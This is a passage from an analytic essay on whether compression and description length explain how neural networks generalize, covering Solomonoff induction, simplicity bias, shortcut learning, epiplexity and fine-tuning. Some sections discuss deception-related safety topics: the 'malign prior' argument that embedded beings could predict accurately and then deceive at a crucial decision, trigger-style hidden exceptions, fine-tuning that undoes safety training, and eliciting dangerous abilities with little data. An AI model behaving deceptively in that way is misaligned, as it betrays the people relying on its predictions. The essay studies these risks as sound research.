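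This part of the argument has a gap. Human behavior comes from brains that roughly have goals and imperfect ways of pursuing them, so the shortest program for $\pi$ might work by computing the sensible $p$ and $R$ and combining them. In that case the three odd pairs would contain the sensible one and be slightly longer than it. We learn more from the sensible pair than from $\pi$, but that isn't decisive, because we learn more from any program than from its output. A similar argument would otherwise count against physics, where we learn more from the laws and initial conditions than from the history of the universe, yet they may be the shortest way to write that history down. Armstrong and Mindermann can answer that people have tried for thousands of years to find a simple way to infer values from behavior and failed, which is some evidence that none exists.

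The result about reversed values still holds despite this objection, but it is easy to overstate. If the reversal takes 10 extra bits, Solomonoff's weights favor the sensible pair by about 1,000 to 1, and a strict search for the shortest pair would choose it. But a difference that small depends on the language used to describe the pairs. Physicists avoid this problem only where rival theories predict different observations. Here both pairs predict the same behavior, and an AI that acted on the reversed values would do the opposite of what the person wants.

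### Programs that contain agents

In 2016 Paul Christiano argued that Solomonoff's prior is "malign", meaning that some of the short programs behind its predictions may contain intelligent beings who manipulate those predictions. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument in detail.

Suppose we use the prior to predict what a person will type next. One program could simulate the person and their surroundings. Another could simulate our whole universe from its beginning and read off what the person types. The second may well be shorter, because the early universe may be easier to describe than a person, and the prior ignores how long the program takes to run. A third program could simulate an even simpler universe, in which intelligent beings evolve and run simulations of ours. If these beings learn where in their universe the program reads its output, they can put their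 own predictions there.

These beings would have a reason to predict accurately for a long time, so that their program keeps its weight, and then to give a false prediction when an important decision depends on it. The deception would not make the program longer, because its text describes only some laws of physics, a starting state and a place to read the output. The beings work out the plan for themselves. Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes would be enough to specify a universe with such beings, based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells whose rules fit in a few bytes of code. Singling out one important decision in our world would take around a million bytes, far more than specifying the other universe.

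Solomonoff's theorem does not exclude this, because it limits the total loss but not when it occurs. If such programs held half the weight and gave the wrong answer at one crucial moment, the predictor would lose one bit.

Several objections concern whether the beings could do this. Solomonoff's prior is uncomputable, so beings inside a program can't compute it or simulate anyone who uses it. In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the blogger nostalgebraist therefore questions what it would mean for them to search for universes where people use the prior. They might use approximations, but then the argument needs those approximations to be good. Beings from many universes might also push in different directions and cancel each other out. Xu replies that weights fall off exponentially with complexity, so the simplest such universe could outweigh the rest.

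In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) takes more seriously an argument he had previously dismissed. Solomonoff's predictor has no built-in assumption that a computer in the universe is running it, so its data could as easily come from the inside of a star as from a camera on a robot. Specifying the robot therefore takes extra bits. Beings in another universe who care only about influencing decisions would need fewer of those bits, because they would already be looking for decision-makers. But Wyeth notes that their universe would have to be simple, evolve intelligence fairly early, have vast computing power, and contain beings who care about influencing other universes. He guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

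Nobody has calculated the weights, and nobody can run Solomonoff's predictor, so the dispute is unlikely to end soon. Still, on this argument, a short program could predict the data correctly for years while being wrong about where they come from. One commenter on Wyeth's post suggests that a limit on running time would exclude such huge simulations. Another replies that it would also exclude our own universe, because simulating it takes far too much computation. The best remaining programs would be efficient shortcuts for prediction, and we would have less reason to expect them to describe what is really going on.

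### What trained networks prefer

Neural networks are subject to such limits, and they don't search through programs in order of length. We need experiments to find out whether they are biased towards simple functions. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis ran such experiments in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions* (2018), and Mingard, Rees and colleagues continued the work in *Deep Neural Networks Have an Inbuilt Occam's Razor* (2025). They chose an untrained network's parameters at random and looked at which function it computed.

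The functions take several yes-or-no inputs and return yes or no. With three inputs there are 8 possible combinations and $2^8 = 256$ functions. If all 256 were equally likely, seeing the answers for six combinations would leave four functions, which split evenly on each of the other two. Such a learner could never do better than chance on new inputs. But Sterkenburg, who discusses the 2025 paper, reports that random networks did not treat functions equally. The probability of a function $f$ roughly followed

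$$P(f) \approx 2^{-\tilde K(f)},$$

where $\tilde K$ estimates complexity with a Lempel–Ziv compressor, a relative of gzip. The result hardly depended on how the experimenters drew the random parameters.

A bias of this strength matters because there are so many complicated functions. Up to $2^K$ functions have descriptions of $K$ bits, so a learner that treated all functions equally would almost always pick a complicated one. Halving a function's probability with each extra bit roughly offsets the greater number of complicated functions. If the real world is also full of simple patterns, this bias would help explain why networks with far more parameters than they need still generalize well. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, found a related bias in language models, which tend to generate low-complexity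 sequences even before training.

Mingard and colleagues see a qualitative similarity between this bias and Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg finds the bias interesting but the comparison unhelpful, because a Lempel–Ziv compressor represents one particular notion of simplicity. That notion can be far from Kolmogorov's. For example, a short program prints the digits of π, but gzip can't find the pattern because the digits contain few useful repetitions. A network with the same bias would treat data from a simple law as noise if the data looked irregular enough. Sterkenburg thinks the next step is to find out which kinds of data the bias suits.

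*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (Wan and Mei, 2025) makes the stronger claim that training a language model approximates Solomonoff's prior and that the model's next-token predictions approximate his predictor. If this only means that the approximation holds for some universal language and some limits on computation, it is true of every computable method, including bad ones. To make the claim informative, one has to name a language in advance and show that the model's probabilities are close to the prior for that language. Even then, Putnam's argument guarantees that there are computable sequences the model can't learn, so Solomonoff's theorem can't hold for it.

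Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed, suggests that short length is the wrong measure of simplicity for networks. The usual estimate of regret, $\tfrac{k}{2}\log_2 n$ bits for $k$ parameters and $n$ items, assumes that every parameter matters and that different parameters give different predictions. In a network, many combinations of parameters compute the same function. For a Bayesian learner, the regret is then about

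$$\lambda \log_2 n,$$

where $\lambda$, the learning coefficient, can be much smaller than $k/2$ and depends on the data as well as the network. Urdshals and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, use it to extend MDL to neural networks. In the Pythia language models, their estimates of $\lambda$ were closely related to how far the models could be compressed.

The learning coefficient $\lambda$ depends on how well a program tolerates errors as well as on its length. On a computer that sometimes misreads a symbol of its program, a symbol that matters normally contributes up to 1/2 to $\lambda$. If the program still gives the right output after $s$ misreadings of that symbol, the contribution is at most $1/(s+2)$, so tolerating two errors halves the maximum. Of two equally long programs with the same output, a Bayesian learner would favor the one that tolerates errors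 better. It is unknown whether ordinary network training does the same.

"Simple" means different things for a universal computer, a file compressor and a neural network, and only the last meaning determines what a trained model learns. For a network that labels photographs, the simplest rule that fits could be "cows are the animals on grass", which is false but works as long as all the photographs come from farms.

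## Whether compression predicts behaviour on unfamiliar data

A network that identifies cows by the grass will miss a cow photographed on a beach. The argument's fourth premise is that success carries over to unfamiliar data like that photograph. This requires something to keep good compressors from using rules like the grass rule, and low log loss on the training data is not enough.

### Predictors that agree on the training data

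Suppose that every cow in the training set stands on grass and no other animal does. One predictor goes by the grass and another by the animal's shape, and both give every training label the same probability. The labels then have the same code length $\ell(D)$ under either rule, and the total descriptions are

$$L_{\text{grass}} + \ell(D) \quad\text{and}\quad L_{\text{shape}} + \ell(D).$$

They differ by $L_{\text{shape}} - L_{\text{grass}}$ bits. More farm photographs lengthen both totals equally, so the difference never changes.

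A Bayesian learner may give each rule a starting weight that halves with every extra bit in the rule's description. If the grass rule is 20 bits shorter than its rival, the odds in its favor are about a million to one, whether the learner has seen a hundred farm photographs or a billion. The Occam bound doesn't help, because it covers only more photographs from farms. How the learner classifies the beach photograph depends on which rule is simpler by the learner's own measure.

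Two labelled photographs of cows on a beach would do more to favour the shape rule than a billion farm photographs. If the grass rule gives the label "cow" a probability of 1/1,000 on each beach photograph and the shape rule gives it nearly 1, each label takes about 10 more bits to encode under the grass rule, so two photographs cancel that rule's advantage.

The same reasoning applies to a predictor that follows the shape rule except in photographs with a certain red symbol, which never appears in training. Describing the exception might take 50 bits. A learner that strictly minimized description length would leave the exception out, but if a less strict learner picked it up, no amount of training data without the symbol would remove it. Fine-tuning a language model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leaves a similar ambiguity. The model sometimes misbehaves in unrelated situations too,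 which researchers call emergent misalignment.

### When a rare case is worth learning

If the training set does contain a few unusual cases, an ideal compressor learns to handle them only if this saves more bits than it costs. Suppose a mechanism takes 10,000 bits to describe and saves 2 bits whenever an input calls for it, which happens once in a million inputs. It saves two millionths of a bit per input on average, so it pays for itself after

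$$\frac{10{,}000}{2 \times 10^{-6}} = 5 \times 10^{9}$$

inputs. With less data than that, the shortest description leaves the mechanism out.

The break-even point is 5,000 uses, however rare they are. With a training set of 15 trillion tokens, a mechanism of this size reaches that point if it is used for only one token in 3 billion. This is a reason to expect large language models to handle many unusual inputs well.

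But the average loss is very weak evidence of whether they do. The mechanism in the example lowers it by two millionths of a bit, too little to notice. Two models with almost the same loss can therefore handle such inputs completely differently, and an input that is rare in training may be common or important in use.

The calculation also assumes that the mechanism must be built from scratch. If the model already contains most of the parts for other purposes, adding the mechanism might take only 500 bits, and 250 uses would save that many. The best argument for the fourth premise relies on such shared parts.

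### Compressing two datasets together

Ilya Sutskever presented this argument in his 2023 Simons Institute talk, *An Observation on Generalization*, which *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) credits with popularizing the compression view of learning. Let $X$ be a large body of unlabelled data and $Y$ the data for the task we care about. If we join them into one file, a good enough compressor will use patterns in $X$ to shorten its code for $Y$. Any saving over compressing them separately comes from structure they share.

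Sutskever makes this precise with conditional Kolmogorov complexity. $K(Y \mid X)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $Y$ when it is allowed to read $X$. The argument has four steps, where $c$ is a constant:

1. Access to $X$ can't hurt, because the program can ignore it: $K(Y \mid X) \le K(Y) + c$.
2. No other method can get much more out of $X$. If a compressor $C$ reads $X$ and encodes $Y$ in $\ell_C(Y \mid X)$ bits, a program can contain $C$ and run it, so $K(Y \mid X) \le \ell_C(Y \mid X) + K(C) + c$.
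3. Compressing the joined file works as well as compressing $Y$ with access to $X$, because $K(X,Y) = K(X) + K(Y \mid X)$, up to a term that grows only logarithmically. This is known as the symmetry of information.
4. Gradient descent on a large neural network searches over small programs, so it approximates the ideal compressor, and the approximation improves as networks grow.

He claims that someone with the ideal compressor need not regret their choice, since no one else could have made much better use of the same data. He does not claim that $X$ will be useful, and if it is random noise, it won't help with anything. As evidence that real networks behave similarly, he pointed to a 2020 experiment by OpenAI, which trained networks only to predict the next pixel of an image. The better a network predicted pixels, the better a simple classifier could label photographs from the network's internal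 activations.

The first three steps are theorems about a compressor that nobody can run, and the fourth is an analogy. Even the theorems' conclusions can fail for networks trained by gradient descent.

Extra information can hurt a network. Earlier work showed that gradient descent can teach a small network the XOR rule, in which the label depends on whether two yes-or-no features differ, from a number of examples roughly proportional to the number $d$ of features. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves that this many examples is no longer enough when the data also contain a simple shortcut that often agrees with the label. The shortcut would hardly delay an ideal compressor. With 1,000 features, naming the two that matter takes 19 bits and naming a single shortcut feature takes 10. If the shortcut is right 90% of the time, encoding the labels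 with it takes another 0.47 bits each, while the XOR rule needs no further bits, so the XOR rule gives the shorter total after about 20 examples.

The symmetry of information also fails when computation is limited. Suppose $X$ lists the products of pairs of 1,000-digit primes and $Y$ lists the primes. A short program can recover $Y$ from $X$ by trying every possible factor, so $K(Y \mid X)$ is tiny. But no known method could do this on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time, so $X$ would be practically no help to a network predicting $Y$. Predicting $X$ from $Y$ only requires multiplication. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* proves that this kind of asymmetry exists for all fast predictors, provided that some functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse, as modern cryptography assumes. In an experiment with a simple rule for updating a row of cells, networks reached the lowest possible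 loss when they predicted the result from the starting row, but not when they predicted the starting row from the result.

Even for the ideal compressor, the argument is too weak to establish the fourth premise. It concerns the number of bits needed to encode $Y$ once $Y$ is available. Suppose $X$ is a set of farm photographs and $Y$ is a set of labelled beach photographs. $K(Y \mid X)$ may be small because a few bits are enough to specify "go by the shape", but those bits come from $Y$. Before seeing any beach photographs, the ideal compressor may still be using the grass rule. So the argument gives a reason to expect quick learning on a related task, but not good behaviour on it from the start.

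### Compression and benchmark scores

In practice, models that compress text well tend to be more capable. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, compared 31 public language models from different organizations. They measured how many bits per character each model needed to encode recent web pages, program code and mathematics papers, using roughly 100 million characters of each. They also tested the models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, programming and mathematics.

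Average scores rose almost linearly as bits per character fell. The correlation was −0.93, and a linear fit predicted a model's average score with a typical error of about 3 percentage points. Within each of the three areas, the correlation was about −0.95.

The relation was much weaker when the text did not match the benchmark, for instance when Huang and colleagues compared mathematics scores with compression of web pages, or knowledge scores with compression of code. They also left Alibaba's Qwen models out of the fit for mathematics because those models, which scored higher than their compression predicted, had probably seen some of the benchmark questions in training.

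So models that compress one kind of text well also tend to do well on closely related tasks, but this is a weaker claim than the fourth premise. The correlation also doesn't show that better compression causes the higher scores, since larger models with more training data tend to do better on both. And the benchmarks were not designed to distinguish between rules that agree on the training data, which the beach photographs do.

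No one seems to have directly repeated the study with newer models. *Information Capacity* (2025) builds on the correlation to compare models' efficiency, and *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) uses the compression rate as a score, but neither use shows whether the relationship is still linear. It may not be, because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning after pretraining, which can raise benchmark scores without improving the compression of ordinary text. Huang and colleagues tested only pretrained models, reasoning that fine-tuned ones are no longer general-purpose compressors.

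### Text from after the training cutoff

A more direct test is to compress text that didn't exist when a model was trained. Li, Guo and colleagues did this in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024), using 14 models and material from every month between 2017 and late 2023. The table shows compressed size as a percentage of original size, comparing the average for 2017–2022 with 2023. Meta's first LLaMA models learned mostly from data up to 2020, and Llama 2's pretraining data ended in September 2022.

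| Compressor | Wikipedia | BBC news | Program code | Scientific papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion parameters | 7.4 → 7.8 | 8.1 → 8.5 | 4.2 → 4.4 | 9.3 → 9.2 |
| LLaMA, 65 billion | 3.6 → 4.7 | 7.2 → 8.0 | 3.3 → 3.8 | 8.4 → 8.4 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 3.4 → 4.0 | 6.7 → 7.4 | 3.5 → 3.8 | 8.3 → 8.2 |
| gzip | 37.8 → 37.7 | 36.5 → 37.3 | 17.9 → 16.2 | 33.1 → 33.0 |

The models still compressed the new text several times better than gzip, so memorization does not explain most of their success. The larger LLaMA model's compression worsened much more on Wikipedia than the smaller one's, which suggests that it had memorized more. Even the 2023 Wikipedia figures may overstate how well the models compress new text, because Li and colleagues followed the same 500 articles throughout and much of the later text may have been old. The news articles are a better test. On these, the larger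 LLaMA model's output grew by 10%, while gzip's grew by only 2%, so the news had not simply become harder to compress.

A smaller test with a newer model gave a similar result. *Investigating the Fundamental Limit* (2026) used a compressor based on Llama 3 on news from December 2025, after the model's training. The compressor reduced the text to 0.75 bits per character, compared with 2.58 for zstd.

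The effect can be much larger when the data is less familiar than new articles about new events. When Li and colleagues tested models on images and sound, every model made the files bigger. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 expanded images to 182% of their original size. Delétang and colleagues had found that the same model compressed images to 53%. One likely reason for the difference is that Delétang and colleagues turned the bytes into ordinary text characters, while Li and colleagues used special tokens that the model reserves for raw bytes and would rarely have seen in training. If so, whether the model could compress images depended on how the bytes were formatted.

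### Predicting when a network takes a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that does well on standard tests but fails under more challenging conditions, as the grass rule does. When a shortcut and a better rule fit the training data equally well, more data can't separate them. Usually one fits slightly better, and description length can then help predict when a network will switch from one to the other.

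*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* treats a network as a learner that minimizes

$$L(p) + N \cdot \text{loss}(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the description length of a rule $p$, $N$ the number of training examples and $\text{loss}(p)$ the average number of bits per label under that rule. Suppose that a color shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and leaves a loss of 0.5 bits per label, while a rule based on shape takes 2,000 bits and leaves 0.2. The learner should switch from color to shape when the extra 1,900 bits pay for themselves, at 1,900/0.3, or about 6,300 examples.

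More data can also make the learner less robust. A third rule could use hidden marks that identify where each image came from. If it takes 12,000 bits and leaves a loss of only 0.1, the learner switches to it after 100,000 examples. The rule fails on new images where the marks are missing or different. In this example, the learner is robust only between about 6,300 and 100,000 examples. Above 100,000, it compresses the training source better but does worse on images from other sources.

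The experiments tested this with images of handwritten digits, which a network had to classify as smaller or greater than 5. The digits' colors partly matched the labels. Each image also came from one of several sources and had a watermark at its edge from a set specific to that source, so a network that learned the watermarks could identify the source. To find out which feature a network relied on, the experimenters shuffled one feature at a time among the test images and measured how much accuracy fell.

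As predicted, networks switched from color to shape as the training set grew, and in the other setting from shape to watermarks. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. A larger set of watermarks, which takes more bits to learn, delayed the switch from shape to watermarks. The networks switched gradually, although the theory predicts a sudden change. The theory considers only rules that use one feature each, but a real network can combine features.

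The experimenters estimated the description lengths in these predictions by training networks. They shuffled every feature but one in the training data, trained a network on the shuffled data and measured the area between its loss curve and its final loss. A feature therefore counts as simple if this type of network learns it quickly when the other features are shuffled. The results show that this learning speed predicts which feature a network relies on when several are available, but not that networks prefer whatever has the shortest program.

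### Memorizing or generalizing in context

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found a similar trade-off in how transformers learn from examples in their input. In one of their three settings there are $D$ urns, each with its own proportions of colored balls. Every training sequence is a series of draws from one urn, and the transformer predicts the next ball. It could do this in two ways:

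- A memorizing predictor stores the proportions in all $D$ urns and uses the draws so far to work out which urn they probably came from.
- A generalizing predictor stores no urns and estimates the proportions by counting colors. With two colors, this is Laplace's rule.

The memorizing predictor has lower loss than the generalizing predictor on the training urns, because it bases its predictions only on the proportions found in those urns, but it does worse on a new urn.

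Wurgaft and colleagues model the transformer as a weighted average of the two. The logarithm of the odds in favor of the memorizing predictor is

$$\eta = \gamma\, N^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L \;-\; \ln 2\,\bigl(K_M^{\beta} - K_G^{\beta}\bigr),$$

where $N$ is the number of training steps, $\Delta L$ is the memorizing predictor's advantage in loss, and $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the complexities of the memorizing and generalizing predictors. To estimate these complexities, they ran ordinary file compressors on the code and data that each predictor needs. The numbers $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fitted to the transformer's behavior. For an ideal Bayesian learner the first term would grow in proportion to $N$, but transformers respond to evidence more slowly.

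Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the transformer generalizes. With a moderate number of urns, the loss term eventually overtakes it, and the transformer switches to memorizing. Its performance on new urns then gets worse while its training loss falls. Storing more urns takes more bits, which delays the switch, and the delay grows faster than the number of urns. Wider networks have a smaller penalty for complexity and memorize more.

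The formula predicted the transformers' outputs closely, with an average $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) of 0.97 for fitting straight-line relationships and an average rank correlation of 0.97 for the urns. The predictions were also accurate for numbers of urns and lengths of training not used to fit the formula. But the sequences all came from tasks like those in training, and Wurgaft and colleagues leave modelling unfamiliar sequences to future work.

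*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) examines a more complex case with four possible strategies. The sequences come from Markov chains, in which the probability of each symbol depends on the one before. A network can either memorize the chains or generalize, and either way it can use the frequencies of single symbols or of pairs. With enough different chains in the training data, the network skipped memorization and moved abruptly to the generalizing strategy that uses pairs. The variety of the training data therefore mattered, which could not have been seen from the amount of data or the final loss.

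### Epiplexity: how much there is to learn

If the choice of data matters this much, it would help to measure how much a dataset can teach. A dataset that is easy to predict gives a low loss but may leave a model with little that it can use elsewhere. *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, by Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, separates what a learner can find in the data from what remains unpredictable to it. Among all programs $P$ that run within a time limit $T$, let $P^*$ be the one that minimizes the two-part code

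$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log_2 P(X)\bigr].$$

The length of the program, $|P^*|$, is the epiplexity of the data. The second term, under $P^*$, is its time-bounded entropy.

A file that repeats 01 forever has low epiplexity because a tiny program predicts it. Coin tosses also have low epiplexity, because they have no pattern for a program to capture, but their time-bounded entropy is high. The output of a good pseudorandom number generator has low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program produced it, but no fast program can detect the pattern, so under a time limit it counts as random.

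The easiest estimate is again the area between a network's loss curve and its final loss. This area is small if the loss drops quickly and then levels off, or if it never falls, and large if the loss falls substantially over a long period. Requential coding, in which a student model learns from a teacher's samples, gives a more rigorous estimate. The loss-curve estimate is typically several times larger, but the two usually rank datasets in a similar order.

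An experiment with chess shows that training data with a higher loss can also have higher epiplexity. The experimenters trained networks on records of games in two formats. One listed the moves and then the final position, which can be found by applying the moves in order. The other gave the final position first, so the network had to infer moves that could have led to it. Both the loss and the estimated epiplexity were higher when the position came first.

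They then fine-tuned the networks on two new tasks. The two did equally well at finding the best move in chess puzzles. The network trained with the position first was clearly more accurate at judging which side was ahead and by how much, despite its worse training loss. The harder format had probably forced it to learn more about positions.

This counts against using low loss alone to predict transfer. High epiplexity is not a reliable substitute, because a network can learn a great deal that is irrelevant to the next task. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity is "not a guarantee of [out-of-distribution] generalization to specific tasks".

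### Choosing data for epiplexity

In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (August 2026) tested whether choosing data with high epiplexity improves transfer. They first trained a separate 124-million-parameter model on each of five kinds of text, such as Wikipedia and program code. The text's estimated epiplexity had a correlation of 0.88 with the model's average score on seven tasks, but with only five data points this is suggestive at best.

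Their selection method, EpiSelect, predicts during training which kinds of text will add the most epiplexity and samples them more often. They compared it with ADO, an earlier method that favors text on which the loss is falling quickly, and with no selection. They trained each model on 15 billion tokens and averaged the scores over ten tasks and three runs.

| Model size | No selection | ADO | EpiSelect |
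|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 38.7% | 39.4% | 39.5% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 42.2% | 42.8% | 43.3% |

The advantage over ADO is within the variation between runs for the small model and half a percentage point for the larger one. Some tasks were also uninformative because they were too hard for models of this size. On WinoGrande, which has two possible answers per question, the best model scored 53%.

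Su and colleagues also used epiplexity to guide how they generated synthetic text. They started with two copies of GPT-2 and rewarded one for writing text that lowered the other's loss on all the synthetic text generated so far. Training on this text made the second copy about 0.15 bits per token worse at predicting real web text. Yet after fine-tuning on seven language tasks, it averaged 76.7, compared with 73.9 for the original GPT-2.

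Here too, a model with a higher loss did better on new tasks, but epiplexity may have contributed little to the improvement. Text from an unmodified GPT-2 raised the score to 76.0, and text from generators trained with two other rewards gave 75.9 and 76.3. Su and colleagues say the differences between these methods are small compared with the variation between runs, and they describe the overall gain as preliminary evidence that synthetic text can help.

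## What description length predicts about fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning uses far less data than pretraining, yet it often changes a model's behavior on inputs well outside that data. It therefore allows sharper tests of the premise that success carries over to unfamiliar data. Description-length arguments predict how much data such a change takes, how far it spreads and how easily later training can reverse it. Experiments could contradict each of these predictions.

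### Do models spring back to their pretraining?

A little further fine-tuning can undo much of a model's safety training, sometimes even when the new data is harmless. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer an explanation based on compression. They treat a trained model as one code for all the data it has learned from. Pretraining text makes up nearly all of that data, so a good code favors it, and further fine-tuning should mostly worsen the compression of the small alignment dataset. They call this elasticity and compare the datasets to springs joined end to end, where a larger dataset is a stiffer spring and stretches less when the pair is pulled.

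Their theorem concerns a large dataset $D_1$, a small one $D_2$ and an even smaller disturbance $D_3$. It assumes the following:

- The model learns a single mixture of the three datasets, weighted by their sizes.
- The datasets are statistically independent of each other.
- Each dataset spreads its probability over the possible responses in the same heavy-tailed way, a Pareto distribution with the same parameters.
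- The model captures the mixture perfectly up to a certain length of response, which grows with the size of the model.

Let $k = |D_1|/|D_2|$ and $l = |D_3|/|D_2|$, and let $\gamma_i$ be the "normalized compression rate" of dataset $D_i$. For large $k$ and small $l$, the theorem states that both rates rise with $l$ and that

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),$$

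where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". With 3 trillion tokens of pretraining text and a million tokens of alignment data, a disturbance should affect the compression of the alignment data about three million times as strongly.

The factor of $k$ is right, but the theorem does not show that the disturbance does any damage to the small dataset. The paper defines $\gamma_i$ as a constant minus the code length, so a rise means better compression, although the text reads it as worse. Let $x_i$ be the probability of a response in $D_i$, divided by the average over all responses. The mixture gives that response a relative probability of $(kx_1 + x_2 + lx_3)/(k+1+l)$. Differentiating the logarithm at $l = 0$ gives, for large $k$,

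$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} \approx \frac{\mathbb{E}[1/x_1]-1}{k}, \qquad \frac{d\gamma_1}{dl} \approx -\frac{\mathbb{E}[1/x_1]-1}{k^2}.$$

Because $x_1$ varies around a mean of 1, the average of $1/x_1$ is above 1. The disturbance therefore slightly improves compression of the small dataset and worsens compression of the large one. The published proof has a positive sign for both because it omits a term as large as the ones it keeps. The large dataset's probabilities predict unrelated responses poorly, and mixing in a third dataset makes those probabilities more even.

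The project page from Peking University gives the theorem under more realistic assumptions, where the pretraining text already contains material similar to the alignment data and the disturbance. But neither version accounts for the order of training. In practice, a million tokens can change a model's behavior a great deal because the model is trained on them last, though they would hardly change it if they were shuffled into a mixture of 3 trillion.

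The case for elasticity therefore depends on the experiments. To test whether pretrained models resist alignment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 (7 and 13 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion) on three datasets, saving a copy of the model after each third of the data. They then trained earlier copies on the responses of later ones, and later copies on the responses of earlier ones. Training later copies on earlier responses gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, by between 0.0002 and 0.096. However, the two directions use different texts, and if the earlier copies write more predictable responses, those responses would be easier to learn even if the models had no tendency to return to their pretrained state.

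A second set of experiments tested whether models rebound. Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B were first trained on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe replies, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe replies. Models given more positive reviews or safe replies scored higher at first but lower by the end. Their scores fell quickly and then leveled off, which Ji and colleagues interpret as a return to the pretraining distribution. The initial drop was faster in larger models, among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, and in versions of TinyLlama that had seen more pretraining text. The pattern persisted when the experimenters swapped the roles of positive and negative reviews.

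These results could have causes other than elasticity. The theorem is about further training on data unrelated to the alignment data, but the experimenters used the opposite of the alignment data. Training on unsafe replies would make a model less safe even without a pull towards pretraining, and larger models may learn faster from any data. A pull towards pretraining also doesn't explain why the models with more positive training ended up scoring lower than the others. The longer training may have also taught them the format of the task, leaving them less to learn from the negative examples.

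Later work supports parts of the account and complicates others. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined models whose behavior had returned to its original level after reverse training. These models still gave the first fine-tuning dataset a higher probability than the base model did, so they encoded it in fewer bits. Models with deeper initial training also relearned the original behavior faster. A pull towards pretraining does not by itself explain these results. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) found that examples whose targets differ most from the aligned model's predictions cause much more reversion than others, so reversion does not depend only on the amount of data.

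### Eliciting an ability or teaching it

Suppose a model gets much better at chemistry after fine-tuning on a few hundred questions. The fine-tuning may have taught it chemistry, or it may have elicited an ability the model already had. The difference matters for safety, because someone with little data could elicit a dangerous ability that is already there. Donoway and colleagues distinguish the two cases using excess description length, which is the prequential code length minus the final model's code length on the same amount of fresh data. Eliciting an ability should take fewer bits, relative to the improvement, than teaching one.

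Their proof that the expected excess description length is never negative assumes that training is population-monotonic, which means that no step makes the model worse on new data on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[L(\theta_j) \mid \theta_{j-1}] \le L(\theta_{j-1}) \quad \text{for every step } j.$$

Here $L$ is the expected loss on the data source, and $\theta_j$ denotes the parameters after step $j$. A learning rate that is too high can violate this condition. So can too many passes over a small dataset, a common risk in fine-tuning.

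In the simplest of several toy examples, a model assigns equal probability to two rules that give opposite answers to every yes-or-no question. The first label takes 1 bit to encode and identifies the rule, so the excess description length is 1 bit. On the next thousand questions, the trained model needs a thousand fewer bits to encode the labels than the untrained one. One bit of information produces this large improvement because the model already contained both rules.

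Donoway and colleagues also argue that one label can remove many more bits of uncertainty about the rule than it takes to encode. This can't happen to a Bayesian learner choosing among equally likely rules with definite answers. If only one of 1,024 rules gives the answer "yes", the learner gives "yes" a probability of 1/1,024, so encoding that label takes 10 bits, which is exactly the uncertainty it removes. The paper's proposition seems to separate the two quantities, but its two conditions together imply that the number of rules equals the number of possible labels, which makes the quantities equal. Elicitation therefore takes few bits because few rules are left to choose from, not because a label removes more bits than it takes to encode.

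In another of the toy models, a rule for rare inputs barely changes the excess description length per example or the average loss. The excess length per example can therefore be low even when the model has changed a lot on such inputs, which may include requests for help with something dangerous.

Teaching has a more distinctive pattern. Suppose a task involves $K$ concepts, each example draws one of them at random, and a concept that the model has not yet seen costs $\Delta$ extra bits. After $n$ examples,

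$$\text{EDL} \approx K\Delta\left[1 - \left(1 + \frac{n}{K}\right)e^{-n/K}\right].$$

With 100 concepts and $\Delta = 3$, the value per example is about 0.14 bits after 10 examples, 0.90 after 179 and 0.30 after 1,000. It starts low because the model still does badly on most fresh data, so little of the code length counts as learned. It peaks at about $1.79K$ examples and then falls because further examples repeat known concepts. With a single concept, the model learns everything from the first example and the value per example falls from then on, which is the pattern for elicitation. In this setup, eliciting and teaching differ only in how many concepts the model lacks at the start.

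When a model is learning a new task, the answer format can make its progress look like elicitation. A model that has to write "The answer is 12" instead of "12" learns the wording from the first few examples. The value per example may then fall, as it does in elicitation, before the model starts to learn the task itself. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer or teaching the format beforehand.

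The companion paper, *Bits That Count*, reports that the two patterns appear in practice. In many cases, a few bits from a single example unlocked much of a model's best performance, and reaching comparable performance took orders of magnitude less information with elicitation than with teaching. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. According to Donoway and colleagues' preview of the experiments, the models ranged from 1 to 14 billion parameters, and random labels gave an excess description length near zero, as expected.

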